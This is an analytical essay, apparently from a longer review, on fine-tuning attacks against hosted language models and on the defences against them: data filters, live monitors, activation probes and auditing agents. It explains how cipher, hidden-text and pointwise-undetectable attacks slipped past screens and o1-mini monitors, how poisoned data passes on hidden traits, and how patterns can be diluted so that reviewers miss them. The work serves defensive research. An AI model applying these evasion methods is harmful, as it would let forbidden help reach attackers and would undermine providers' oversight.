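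Until recently, gradients took too much computation to use on large files. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the computation by compressing each gradient and calculating it only for the last four blocks of the network. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open dataset for training assistants, in about an hour on eight graphics processors, then removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe replies. Models trained on the remainder, which they call SafeTulu, better resisted GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model will answer it. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset, and the improvement held for Qwen, Llama and Olmo models.

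The filter did better than both the earlier gradient method and a language model that judged each example's content, which is further evidence that judging examples by their content is the wrong test. But 22% is the best case, and if it is a relative reduction, nearly four in five of the attacks that succeeded before would still succeed. The experiment also measured resistance to a specialised attack, so it gives little evidence of how often the models would answer plain harmful requests.

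Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared 6,000 insecure programs with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, measuring how similar each program's gradient was to those of the harmful replies that the trained model later gave. A randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Computing these scores requires the misaligned model and its harmful replies, which a provider screening a new file doesn't have yet. The researchers also found that the signal did not always transfer from one model to another.

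### What the filters throw away

Removing the top fifth of a ranking discards the same share of any dataset, which in Tulu 3 came to about 188,000 examples. These included direct coding tasks, arithmetic word problems, and records of software tools failing to run. None of this is harmful, and businesses want assistants to handle much of it. SafeTulu models largely kept their scores on general, coding, mathematics and medical tests, and some improved. The full dataset has nearly a million examples, so enough arithmetic probably remains for a model to learn from.

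If a customer has only 50 examples, removing ten may remove every example of a particular kind, such as the return of an opened drill at the hardware shop. If the shop's chats are written as numbered steps, the ranking may also pick out examples because of that format, which the shop is paying to teach. The published tests use large general datasets, so they provide little evidence about small, specialized files like this one.

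Filtering by gradient size raises a similar problem. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses Guan and colleagues' signal as a defence, leaving out examples with large gradients. It first drops examples that the model predicts very well or very badly, which leaves about 68% of the candidates, and then trains on those whose gradients are closest to the median size. Across four settings of the filter, the attack success rate stayed between 2.7% and 6.6%, and the average task score between 57.1 and 59.3. The method is convenient for a provider because it needs no safety data. But text that a model predicts badly is often text of a kind it has seen little of, so data in a rare language would be among the first data the filter removed.

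*GradShield* (2026) avoids some of this waste by testing before it filters. It fine-tunes the model on the customer's whole file and measures its safety. If the model passes, the customer gets it. If it fails, the method scores the examples and searches for a filtering cut-off that meets separate standards for safety and usefulness. Most honest customers would then keep all their data, but a file that fails may need several rounds of training and testing, and the provider would have to pay for them or pass on the cost.

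The provider could also leave the customer's file alone and add examples of refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Adding 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples lowered the harmful-answer rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. The original rate had been 5.5%, so the extra examples recovered less than half of the loss, and adding more than 250 made little difference. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safety examples reduced the harm from their outliers. Adding more open refusals kept reducing the harm, while adding more neutral answers to harmful questions sometimes increased it slightly.

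### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these filters assume that the damaging examples share features with unsafe replies or stand out from the rest of the file. Subliminal learning challenges that assumption further, because a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes took on the teacher's love of cats, which showed both when it was asked about its favourite animal and in the cat-themed tone of its other replies.

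The numbers contained no reference to cats, so neither a moderation classifier nor a careful human reader could have found the trait in them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team found it in Gemma-3-4B. Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

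Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student were built on different base models, which suggests that the trait passes through small regularities that reflect the teacher's weights. A student that starts from nearly the same weights moves towards the teacher as it learns to imitate the numbers, while a student that starts from different weights learns only to write numbers. Text by people or by another company's model should therefore not carry a trait in this way.

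However, customers of a fine-tuning service can easily meet this condition by accident. A business might have GPT-4.1 write training conversations and then fine-tune GPT-4.1 on them. If the business's instructions gave the model an odd habit while it wrote the conversations, the fine-tuned model could pick up that habit, even if the business had deleted every visible trace of it. To detect this, a provider could check whether a customer's file matches text that the provider's own models had produced for that customer, but many ordinary files would also match.

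How much the effect matters in practice may depend on how the provider trains. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. OpenAI does not publish the details of its training procedure, so the researchers worked on open models.

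## The argument that checking examples one at a time cannot be enough

Most of the attacks described so far leave a trace in a single example or conversation. A model trained on identity-shifting or ordinary data writes openly harmful replies, which a filter on live traffic can read, and the letter cipher looks strange to anyone who opens the file. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker can avoid leaving either trace. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and at the University of Oxford. The title of their first version, released in February 2025, referred to defending fine-tuning services in general. They presented a revision at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, with a title that refers only to pointwise defences, which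 check examples one at a time. The revised abstract also recommends research on "multi-point defences".

### What the argument assumes a check must pass

Davies and colleagues call a conversation benign if both the user and the model follow the provider's usage policies, and unsuspicious if the model, before fine-tuning, was likely enough to give the same reply. An attack is "pointwise undetectable" when every training example and every later conversation with the fine-tuned model is both benign and unsuspicious.

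The researchers then assume that a per-example check should pass any natural conversation in which nobody breaks a rule. If an attacker can build a harmful file entirely from such conversations, the file passes, however accurate the classifier is. The provider can avoid this by rejecting some of these conversations, but then honest customers couldn't train on them either.

Egler and colleagues use the term more loosely, for files in which each training example looks harmless, whatever the fine-tuned model later writes. The 2024 ciphers don't meet the stricter definition, because the original model would almost never produce ciphertext unprompted.

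### Requests that contain harmful text

The argument depends on providers allowing some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the requested task is acceptable. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 explicitly allowed this by instructing models to translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplied, provided they added no significant new information. Court translators and forum moderators depend on that permission. Harmful text can also appear by accident, for instance when an assistant reads a web page for a user.

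This assumption is realistic for live use but less so for training files. Ayala's organisation was training a classifier on violent messages when Microsoft's checks stopped the job because of the violence in the data. A provider that blocks every such file loses some honest customers, but it also closes part of the gap that the researchers describe.

They anticipated this response and tested versions of their attack whose training files contained no harmful text. Before any monitoring, the finished GPT-4o models still correctly answered 96.7% and 98.4% of forbidden questions about explosives, and 69.2% and 79.5% of those about copyright violation. A provider would therefore also have to keep harmful text away from the finished model, which would make a moderation assistant useless.

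In one of the two versions, however, the training replies no longer suited the requests, so the examples didn't meet the researchers' own definition of unsuspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) rebuilt both attacks from harmless questions and reports a score of 100% for a GPT-5 judge on each, apparently with no false alarms. It calls the judge an "oracle", which usually means the judge knew what to look for. A provider screening a stranger's file would not have that advantage, so the result is probably better evidence of what a well-informed reader could find than of what a routine screen would.

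*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) supports the assumption with a different argument. Providers decide what a model may release before they can see what the user does with it, and an attacker can copy any context an honest user supplies. The paper concludes that a provider cannot offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once. It proposes trusted credentials, which add information about the user that is hard to copy. Verifying customers would address the problem Davies and colleagues raise without requiring better classifiers, but it would shut out some honest customers, as would Halawi and colleagues' proposal for trusted partners.

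### Replies that vary without looking odd

The argument also requires the model to have several ordinary ways of replying, with the same range of variation across many requests. Language models easily meet this requirement because they choose their words partly at random. Two replies to one question may differ in phrasing, or in substance where several answers are correct. Davies and colleagues note that even variation in length or style would be enough. A provider could remove the variation only by making the model answer every request of a given type identically, but customers pay for fine-tuning largely to control how a model words its replies.

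It is less clear that the replies in the experiments were all unsuspicious. The researchers counted how many replies the original model wrote before one matched a reply from the fine-tuned model. For GPT-4o, the most common reply took fewer than two attempts on average. The rarest took about 128, and 820 in one case, even though the researchers used a setting that made the model's output more varied than usual. The definition requires a "sufficiently high" likelihood but gives no figure, so a reply that the model would write less than 1% of the time can count as natural.

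A screen could hardly reject replies for being that rare, though. In an honest file of 1,000 examples, about ten would, by chance, be replies that the original model gives only 1% of the time.

### Two fair coins

A set of examples can contain a pattern that no single example contains. Suppose two people each flip a coin many times and write their results side by side, one row per flip. In one record the two people's results are independent, and in another the second person has copied the first person's result every time.

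| What a tester examines | Independent coins | Copied results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any single flip is heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the two results in a row match | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance that 20 rows in succession all match | About 1 in a million | 1 |

Each column of results looks fair in both records, so a tester who examines only single flips will find nothing wrong, however many they check. Comparing the columns reveals the problem in only about 20 rows.

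The same point holds for any check on single items. Let P be the distribution of items in the suspicious record and Q the distribution in the honest one. For every possible check,

$$\Pr_P(\text{flag}) - \Pr_Q(\text{flag}) \;\le\; \max_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|$$

where S ranges over all sets of items. The right-hand side is the largest difference between the two distributions. When single items have the same distribution in both records, it is zero, and the check flags suspicious items exactly as often as honest ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates together.

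A fine-tuning example contains a request and a reply, so a per-example check sees something closer to a whole row than to a single flip. That helps less than it might seem. A row with two heads turns up a quarter of the time with independent coins and half the time with copied ones, so it is only twice as likely in the dishonest record. After n matching rows the evidence has grown to

$$\frac{\Pr(n \text{ matching rows} \mid \text{copied})}{\Pr(n \text{ matching rows} \mid \text{independent})} = 2^n$$

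which passes a million at n = 20. A check that starts afresh with every row never gets beyond a factor of two. If it flagged every matching row, it would flag half the rows in an honest record.

The attack likewise encodes the forbidden information in variation among the model's ordinary replies, each of which the original model could have written without any such purpose. The coin example is cleaner than the real case, because the attacker's examples may not have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, and a per-example check can use any difference. For example, few honest customers upload files full of questions about explosives.

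### Forbidden questions and the institute's monitors

Davies and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, called A and B here, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's screen accepted the training files. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models forbidden multiple-choice questions that had not appeared in training, 61 about improvised explosives and 39 about copyright violation. AI models wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those on which o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on the answer. Each question began with a statement of illegal intent to make clear that it was not asked out of curiosity.

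They also built two monitors for live conversations, to test the attack against something stronger than OpenAI's screen. Both used o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and judged one conversation at a time. One checked whether the conversation broke the Model Spec. The other checked whether the reply was harmful or suspicious, or whether the whole exchange was so unusual that it might be an attempt to get around a safety mechanism.

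The researchers refined the monitors' instructions using two public collections that test for excessive caution, along with direct answers and refusals to their own practice questions. They didn't use any of the four attacks for this. The live monitors judged between 96.8% and 100% of conversations correctly on the two public collections. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without either monitor blocking the conversation.

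| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Hidden text | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |
| Version A | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Version B | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |

The monitors blocked between 65.6% and 76.9% of the encoded conversations. With version A, the attacker lost one correct answer out of 99 to the monitors. The samples are small, but a gap that large can't be due to chance.

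The explosives scores without monitors show another advantage over the ciphers, probably because versions A and B required no new code. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning taught the model only a new way to express an answer it had already worked out internally. If so, the attack gives access to knowledge the model already has, much as identity-shifting does, and the near-perfect scores are partly due to the test consisting of questions that three models easily agreed on.

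### What the monitors reacted to

The researchers asked the monitors to explain their verdicts and found that many correct verdicts were based on misunderstandings. They warned that such explanations may not reflect a model's actual reasons, but the errors followed a pattern.

The Model Spec monitor flagged 32.8% of the hidden-text conversations about explosives and 19.7% of the letter-cipher ones. It usually did so because it didn't recognise the assistant's reply as encoded, and so mistakenly judged that the assistant had disobeyed an instruction to reply in code. Davies and colleagues thought that a monitor that didn't make this mistake would flag almost none of these conversations as violations, unless it could decode them.

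The suspicion monitor missed encoded conversations for reasons that look easy to fix. Its instructions never defined "suspicious", and it sometimes treated the system prompt as proof that a conversation was legitimate, although an attacker can write that prompt. It also interpreted the one-letter encoded reply "k" as "okay". The researchers expected a better monitor to flag nearly all the encoded conversations. When they replaced o1-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Model Spec monitor flagged far more of them because Claude could decode the requests, though it often failed to detect that the replies were encoded too.

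The table therefore understates how exposed the older ciphers are. Better monitors would not help against version A, because no single conversation contains a code for a stronger model to break.

Version B is harder to classify. The suspicion monitor blocked at least 15 of its 100 conversations. The researchers attribute this to error because the monitor was reacting to harmful text in the request when its instructions told it to judge the reply. By their definition they are right, and an honest moderation assistant would set off the same false alarms. But a provider that counted alarms for each customer might still find them useful. If each of a customer's conversations had an independent 15% chance of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one alarm in ten conversations would be about 80%, and over a few hundred conversations the customer's alarm rate would stand out. Counting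 alarms by customer already goes beyond pointwise checking, and the researchers designed their attack only against checks that keep no record of earlier conversations.

### How much the result proves

The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions. An attacker who can write four options, one of them correct, already knows a good deal, and a reply that picks one of the four conveys at most two bits of information. By a long-standing estimate, English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a page of 3,000 letters would take about 1,500 such replies. Davies and colleagues sketch an extension to free-form answers but did not test it, and they expected it might reduce the model's ability. Anyone who used the extension for a long document would also give the provider many conversations to compare.

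The main experiments also assume that the attacker has similar questions with known answers. The versions trained without harmful text make this less of a limit, because the models applied what they had learned from harmless questions to forbidden ones, though they did clearly worse on copyright.

The researchers don't think the attack is the most practical way to misuse a model, and they conclude that publishing it does not raise the risk in the short term. A wrongdoer in 2025 could get longer and more useful answers with NOICE, which produced complete harmful replies from GPT-4o. The experiment is valuable as a counterexample to the idea that better per-example checks would eventually catch everything, because it shows that a file can enable an attack even when every example in it deserves to pass.

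The argument does not show that fine-tuning services are indefensible. In a short summary on the institute's website, Davies and colleagues call current defences against fine-tuning misuse ineffective, which is a broader claim than their tests support. They did not try their attack against probes of the model's internal states, training methods that make refusals harder to remove, or tests of the finished model other than OpenAI's own. They list all of these as possible defences and encourage others to evaluate them.

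### What a check on many examples would have to test

In the coin example, the tester knew which two columns to compare and knew that honest coins don't agree more than half the time. A provider has neither piece of knowledge. Replies are supposed to depend on requests, so a link between the two isn't suspicious in itself. The provider would have to ask whether the link differs from the one that the original model would produce. For some feature u of the requests and some feature v of the replies, one possible measure is

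$$T = \sum_{u,v} \hat p(u,v)\,\log\frac{\hat p(v \mid u)}{p_\theta(v \mid u)}$$

Here p̂ denotes shares in the customer's file and p_θ the original model's probabilities, which the provider can estimate by sending that model the same requests. T is zero when the replies in the file vary with the requests just as the original model's would, and it rises as they depart from that pattern.

Files from honest customers would also score high, because T measures how much a file would change the model, and customers pay for that change. The hardware shop, for example, wants replies about returns to mention its 30-day rule, which the original model's replies would not include. To tell the shop from an attacker, the provider would have to judge the customer's purpose and decide whether each departure from the original model's behaviour has an innocent explanation. This is one reason for interest in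 agents that read the whole file.

The provider also has to choose u and v from an enormous number of candidates, and the feature that matters may not appear on the surface of the request. Testing many candidates requires few extra matching rows. Suppose a provider tests a million pairs of features, each with a 50% chance of matching any given row by coincidence. Requiring 20 matching rows would produce about one false alarm per file, and requiring 40 would reduce that to about one per million files. A file of 1,000 examples is large enough to contain 40 matching rows. Including the right pair among the million is harder.

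Attackers can make the comparison harder by spreading the pattern over more kinds of reply. Suppose a reviewer reads ten suspicious examples together. If the pattern uses four kinds of reply equally often, about 11 of the 45 possible pairs will share a kind, which the reviewer could notice. If it uses 36 kinds, only about one pair will. Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could still learn a pattern with nine times as many kinds of reply, from a file no larger than before and with only a small rise in invalid answers. However, the finished model favoured some kinds of reply over others, so the pattern might be easier to see in its live conversations than in the file.

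Padding the file with unrelated examples has a similar effect. If one example in ten belongs to the attack, only about one pair in a hundred consists of two attack examples, so a reviewer who draws small random samples will seldom see two matching examples together. A provider can read more of the file at once, but each job then costs more.

The researchers showed that a model can learn a thinly spread pattern, but they did not build a detector that checks many examples together, so they did not show that one would miss the pattern. They consider the problem a diffuse threat, the AI safety term for many individually harmless actions that add up to an unacceptable result. Another example is a programmer who plants many small weaknesses in a large body of software, none of them serious alone. The researchers think such threats favour the attacker, because finding them takes expensive auditing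 that tends to raise false alarms.

*Phantom Transfer* offers some evidence that checks can fail even when they look beyond obvious content. It tested several checks on training data, including a filter based on word frequencies and review by a language model. Both did well against an older kind of hidden trigger, where an odd inserted word made the examples easy to spot. On the paper's own poisoned datasets, which pass on a hidden preference to the model trained on them, none of the checks detected more than 6%. Those datasets carry a different kind of pattern from the one that Davies and colleagues used, and a check that compared requests with replies across the whole file might do better or worse.

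## Reading a model's internal activations to detect encoded training

Davies and colleagues listed probes of a model's internal states among the defences they had not tested. These probes use the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, which a moderation classifier does not use. The model can decode a customer's cipher even when the provider cannot. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues trained a probe to recognise harmful requests in encoded text, and other researchers took up the idea in 2026.

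### From internal states to a score

A probe takes a model's activations as input. These are the lists of numbers the model computes for every token after each layer. Llama 3.1 70B, the open model that Youstra and colleagues used, has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of this model on each of several datasets, some harmless and some written in a cipher. They sent the copies requests and recorded the activation at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text. They used layer 32, although nearby layers worked almost as well and only those at the very start and end did worse. They then labelled each activation 1 for a harmful request or 0 for a harmless one. In their published algorithm, the harmful training examples come from the cipher-trained copies and the harmless ones from copies trained on harmless tasks.

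The probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the list h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here w is the list of weights and σ makes the conversion. The usual way to train such a classifier is to choose w and b to minimise

$$-\sum_j \big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big]$$

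where y is the label of example j. This rewards scores near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, and b was −1. An activation of (2, −1) would score about 0.82, and one of (0.2, 0.6) would score about 0.40.

The provider chooses the score at which it acts. Youstra and colleagues suggest setting two thresholds, rejecting anything above the higher one and reviewing anything in between. They trained a single probe on the activations of all the copies together, and they credit this choice for the probe's success on ciphers it had not been trained on. The provider also doesn't need a new probe for each customer.

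### Why encoded text shows its meaning inside the model

To answer an encoded request, a model has to work out what the request means. The GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues trained could answer encoded exam questions that were not in its training data, so its activations must have differed by subject. A probe uses activations that the model computes after at least partly decoding the request, whereas a moderation classifier receives only the ciphertext.

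A model fine-tuned on a cipher probably also reuses its existing computations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning largely keeps these computations and adds to them. If the model learns the cipher by converting it into the representations it already uses for plain English, a boundary that separates harmful from harmless requests in plain English should still separate them after the conversion.

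He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested this with probes built for the original model, before it had learned any cipher. Their probe gives every token a score z, without the final σ step, and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In training, the score for a whole conversation is the mean of its eight highest windows:

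$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad z_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar z_t$$

One alarming word therefore isn't enough to produce a high score. The researchers measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 50%.

The probe scored about 60% on text in five ciphers when it was attached to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could not interpret them. After fine-tuning taught the model the ciphers, the same probe scored 98.85% without retraining, compared with 99.90% on plain text. Because only the model's ability to decode the text had changed, this is the best evidence that such a probe responds to meaning and not to odd-looking text.

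The result is also surprising because Youstra and colleagues had judged that 8-billion-parameter model too weak for cipher attacks. Recognising a harmful subject in enciphered text may take less ability than writing a useful answer in cipher. If so, a probe would work on some models that are too weak for the attack.

### The cipher benchmark

Youstra and colleagues built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to measure how many attacks a defense catches and how often it wrongly flags honest customers. It contains seven cipher-trained models. Three use versions of the letter cipher from Halawi and colleagues, one uses that team's hidden-text scheme, one uses a variant of that scheme, and two use other character ciphers. They trained the probe on four of these encodings and kept three for testing.

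The harmless side includes six fine-tuning jobs that imitate ordinary uses: two on general conversation, two on proteins, one on conversations written by GPT-4, and one on exam questions. The researchers also trained 57 models on one exam subject each. They sent the harmless models ordinary requests for their task and some harmful requests in plain text, since an honest customer's model can still receive those.

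The table gives the share of encoded harmful requests that each monitor caught. The researchers tested the probe, the Claude model they had told to reject encrypted messages, and the fine-tuned model, which they gave similar instructions for judging its own input.

| Encoding | Used to train the probe | Claude | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter cipher, versions 1 and 2 | Yes | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 100% |
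| Letter cipher, version 3 | No | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Hidden text, variant | Yes | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Hidden text, original | No | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Character cipher 1 | Yes | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Character cipher 2 | No | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The probe detects over 99% on average, as claimed, but it caught only 96.8% on one unseen cipher, where both other monitors did better. That cipher belongs to the same family as two in the probe's training, so ciphers from unfamiliar families are not necessarily harder to detect. The probe's advantage is on hidden text, which doesn't look encoded. Claude missed more than half of the harmful requests in one hidden-text scheme. A provider concerned only with text that looks like gibberish could do about as well with a text monitor.

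On the harmless models' test sets, the probe classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly, including on three sets that its training had not covered. All of these test sets also contain harmful requests, so the accuracy gives only an upper bound on the false positive rate. If half of the requests in a set were harmless, an accuracy of 99.6% would mean a false positive rate of at most 0.8%. The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate", and the rates vary with the threshold.

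### How much a high score promises

He and colleagues show that AUROC can overstate how well a monitor works at low false positive rates. Their Llama probe averaged 98.21% across two plain-text biology test sets, but only 82.15% on a stricter version of the measure that covers false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The 98.85% AUROC on ciphers is therefore not enough to determine how many attacks a provider would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

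The same study compared the probe with a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations from their text. On the stricter measure, the two scored about the same on biology (82.15% for the probe and 82.40% for the text classifier). The probe did better on chemistry (76.33% against 66.39%) and worse on a general set of high-stakes conversations (66.50% against 74.00%). On plain text, the probe's main advantage is its size, since it needed 262,000 additional parameters and the text classifier needed about 90 million. On encoded text, a probe also has access to information that the text classifier lacks.

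He and colleagues found that their probe did worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, which can resemble the planning of an attack even when the user is honest. On 50 requests to generate molecules, the Llama probe scored 62.33% on the stricter measure, compared with 99.87% on college-level and school science questions. A pharmaceutical company's fine-tuned model might therefore set off more false alarms than the CIFR protein results suggest.

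### Did the probe detect harm or training?

A probe can learn any difference between its two groups of examples, including differences the researcher didn't intend. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes a probe trained to distinguish a model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test, from the original model. The probe separated the two perfectly, but it also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of examples from two models that had gone through similar fine-tuning without learning to sandbag, because it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

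Using a harmless fine-tuned model as the control solved that problem within one training run. On three new pairs of models, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, where 0.5 is chance. Youstra and colleagues avoided the first problem by taking their harmless examples from fine-tuned models, and they also tested their probe on models from training runs that were not used to build it.

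Every encoded request in the benchmark is harmful, because the researchers did not define what harmless use of a cipher-trained model would be. A probe that flagged all encoded text would therefore score 100% on every row of the table. The protein results are some evidence that the probe does not do this, since protein data is also unusual and the probe let nearly all of it through. The researchers also found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to its training greatly improved it. The added training may have taught the probe to recognize harm in encoded text, or only to recognize encoded text.

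They could have tested this with the harmless instructions they had already used to teach each model its cipher. A probe that responds to harm should give those instructions low scores. The result would matter a great deal to an honest customer who uses a private notation.

Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction their probe used from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and some signal lasted until about the 300th. They concluded that the model represents harm along many directions, so any one probe might miss some of them. In support, they added such directions to the model's activations, which made it answer a request about hacking that it would otherwise have refused. As with the earlier finding, though, the separation may have another explanation,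 because groups that differ in many ways at once, in encoding as well as content, would also be separable along many directions.

### New models, new encodings and attackers who adapt

A probe's weights are specific to one model's activations, so a provider has to train a new probe for each new base model, though transferring an existing probe may save some of the work. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe developed on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and moved to a 70-billion-parameter one reached an AUROC of 94.8%, close to the 96.0% of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance. Fine-tuning can also leave an existing monitor outdated, according to the paper, although its transferable probes held up better than standard ones when the researchers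 fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals.

It is also unclear how well probes would work on harder ciphers, which future models may be able to learn. A model might decode such a cipher only gradually, while it writes its reply. The activation at the end of the request would then contain little of the meaning, so a probe that scores every token, like the one from He and colleagues, would have a better chance than one that reads only that activation. But all five ciphers used to test that probe work character by character, and none hides a message inside English.

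Neither team tested an attacker who tried to defeat the probe. He and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might dilute the signal with harmless material, and they cite a 2025 study in which McGuinness and colleagues found that models can learn to disguise their activations from monitors they didn't encounter in training. Evading the probe is harder for a customer of a closed service than for a researcher with an open model, because the customer has neither the weights nor the probe and can't calculate how editing the file would change the score. But the customer can submit several files and see which models the provider blocks.

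### Asking the weights for a description

A probe gives only a number, so a reviewer can't learn from it what the customer taught the model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own new behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire safety risks. They then trained the extra weights on all the copies together, so that each copy described its behaviour correctly when asked. None of the copies had learned a cipher.

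The researchers attached these weights to nine models that had gone through cipher attacks. A second step condensed each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and the method succeeded at least once in five runs for seven of the nine models. It revealed that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but its guesses never mentioned the ciphers. The test covered only attacked models, so it did not measure the false positive rate. With five guesses per model, some false accusations of honest customers seem likely. The method's advantage is that the provider needs neither the training file nor any knowledge of the cipher.

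### Attacks without a code

Youstra and colleagues tested their probe as a monitor of live requests. They also mention using its scores to reject whole datasets. A provider could do this by running the customer's training examples through the fine-tuned model before releasing it. If those examples include harmful requests in a cipher, the model that learned the cipher will decode them.

That second use would fail on identity-shifting, NOICE and ordinary data, because those files have no harmful meaning to decode. Probing live requests is more promising. In the *DataShield* experiments, the fine-tuned model still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, so a probe might flag the harmful ones. But those requests are in plain English, so an ordinary classifier could flag them too.

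It is less clear whether a probe would detect the attack that Davies and colleagues designed. Its replies are ordinary, but the model may work out the forbidden answer internally before replying, and a probe might detect that. The harmful text in the requests could also trigger the probe, as it would if the model were an honest content moderator. Youstra and colleagues had not trained their probes on this kind of attack and left the question to later research.

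### Use by providers

Running a probe requires access to a model's activations. OpenAI and Google have that access for their own models, but fine-tuning APIs return text, so outside researchers cannot test probes on closed models. All the cipher results above come from Llama models.

Companies are developing probes for general misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how researchers turned probes from a tool for studying models into safety monitors that need little compute. Anthropic supported the work of both Youstra's and He's teams. OpenAI and Microsoft do not include probes in their documented checks on fine-tuning jobs. When Egler and colleagues listed current checks in 2025, they named only filters on the training data, tests of the finished model and moderation of live use. A provider could be running probes on customers' models without announcing it, but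 none of these sources describes a provider doing so.

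## An auditing agent that inspects the whole fine-tuning job

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues described an agent that audits a fine-tuning job without the access to a model's internal states that a probe needs. The agent is a language model that is given the customer's training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It investigates the job, rates its risk and writes a report, whereas a probe returns only a number. With all its tools, the agent caught harmful jobs in 56.2% of audits at a false positive rate of 1%.

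The method comes from exercises in which people tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A human auditor can attempt each exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. The Anthropic research post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposed using language models instead, since researchers can run many from the same starting point and compare the results. Egler and colleagues adapted the idea to fine-tuning. Their agent can compare the fine-tuned model with the original, but it also has to judge jobs that may have nothing wrong with them, which the earlier exercises did not require.

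### Six tools and a risk score

The agent is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no extra training. The researchers did not use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers or material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The agent has two tools for reading the training file. One displays a single example at a time. The other covers the whole file by splitting it into blocks of 100 examples and passing each block to a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, which copies out any suspicious lines. Haiku then summarizes the findings.

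Three more tools test the models. One sends the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model and returns both replies. Another runs a standard benchmark, the set of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, and reports how many the model answered. The third runs an adapted version of the benchmark that lets the agent change the form of those requests first. The sixth tool runs Python code, which the agent mostly uses to encode and decode text.

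The agent uses these tools in any order, usually for about 20 turns, and then writes a report with a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved appropriately throughout, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures. The researchers instruct the agent to consider whether harmful replies are specific enough to be useful, and whether the bad behaviour stays within one subject. The instructions do not describe particular attacks, because the researchers wanted the agent to work on new ones too. The provider chooses the score at which it blocks a job.

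### Eight attacks and five harmless jobs

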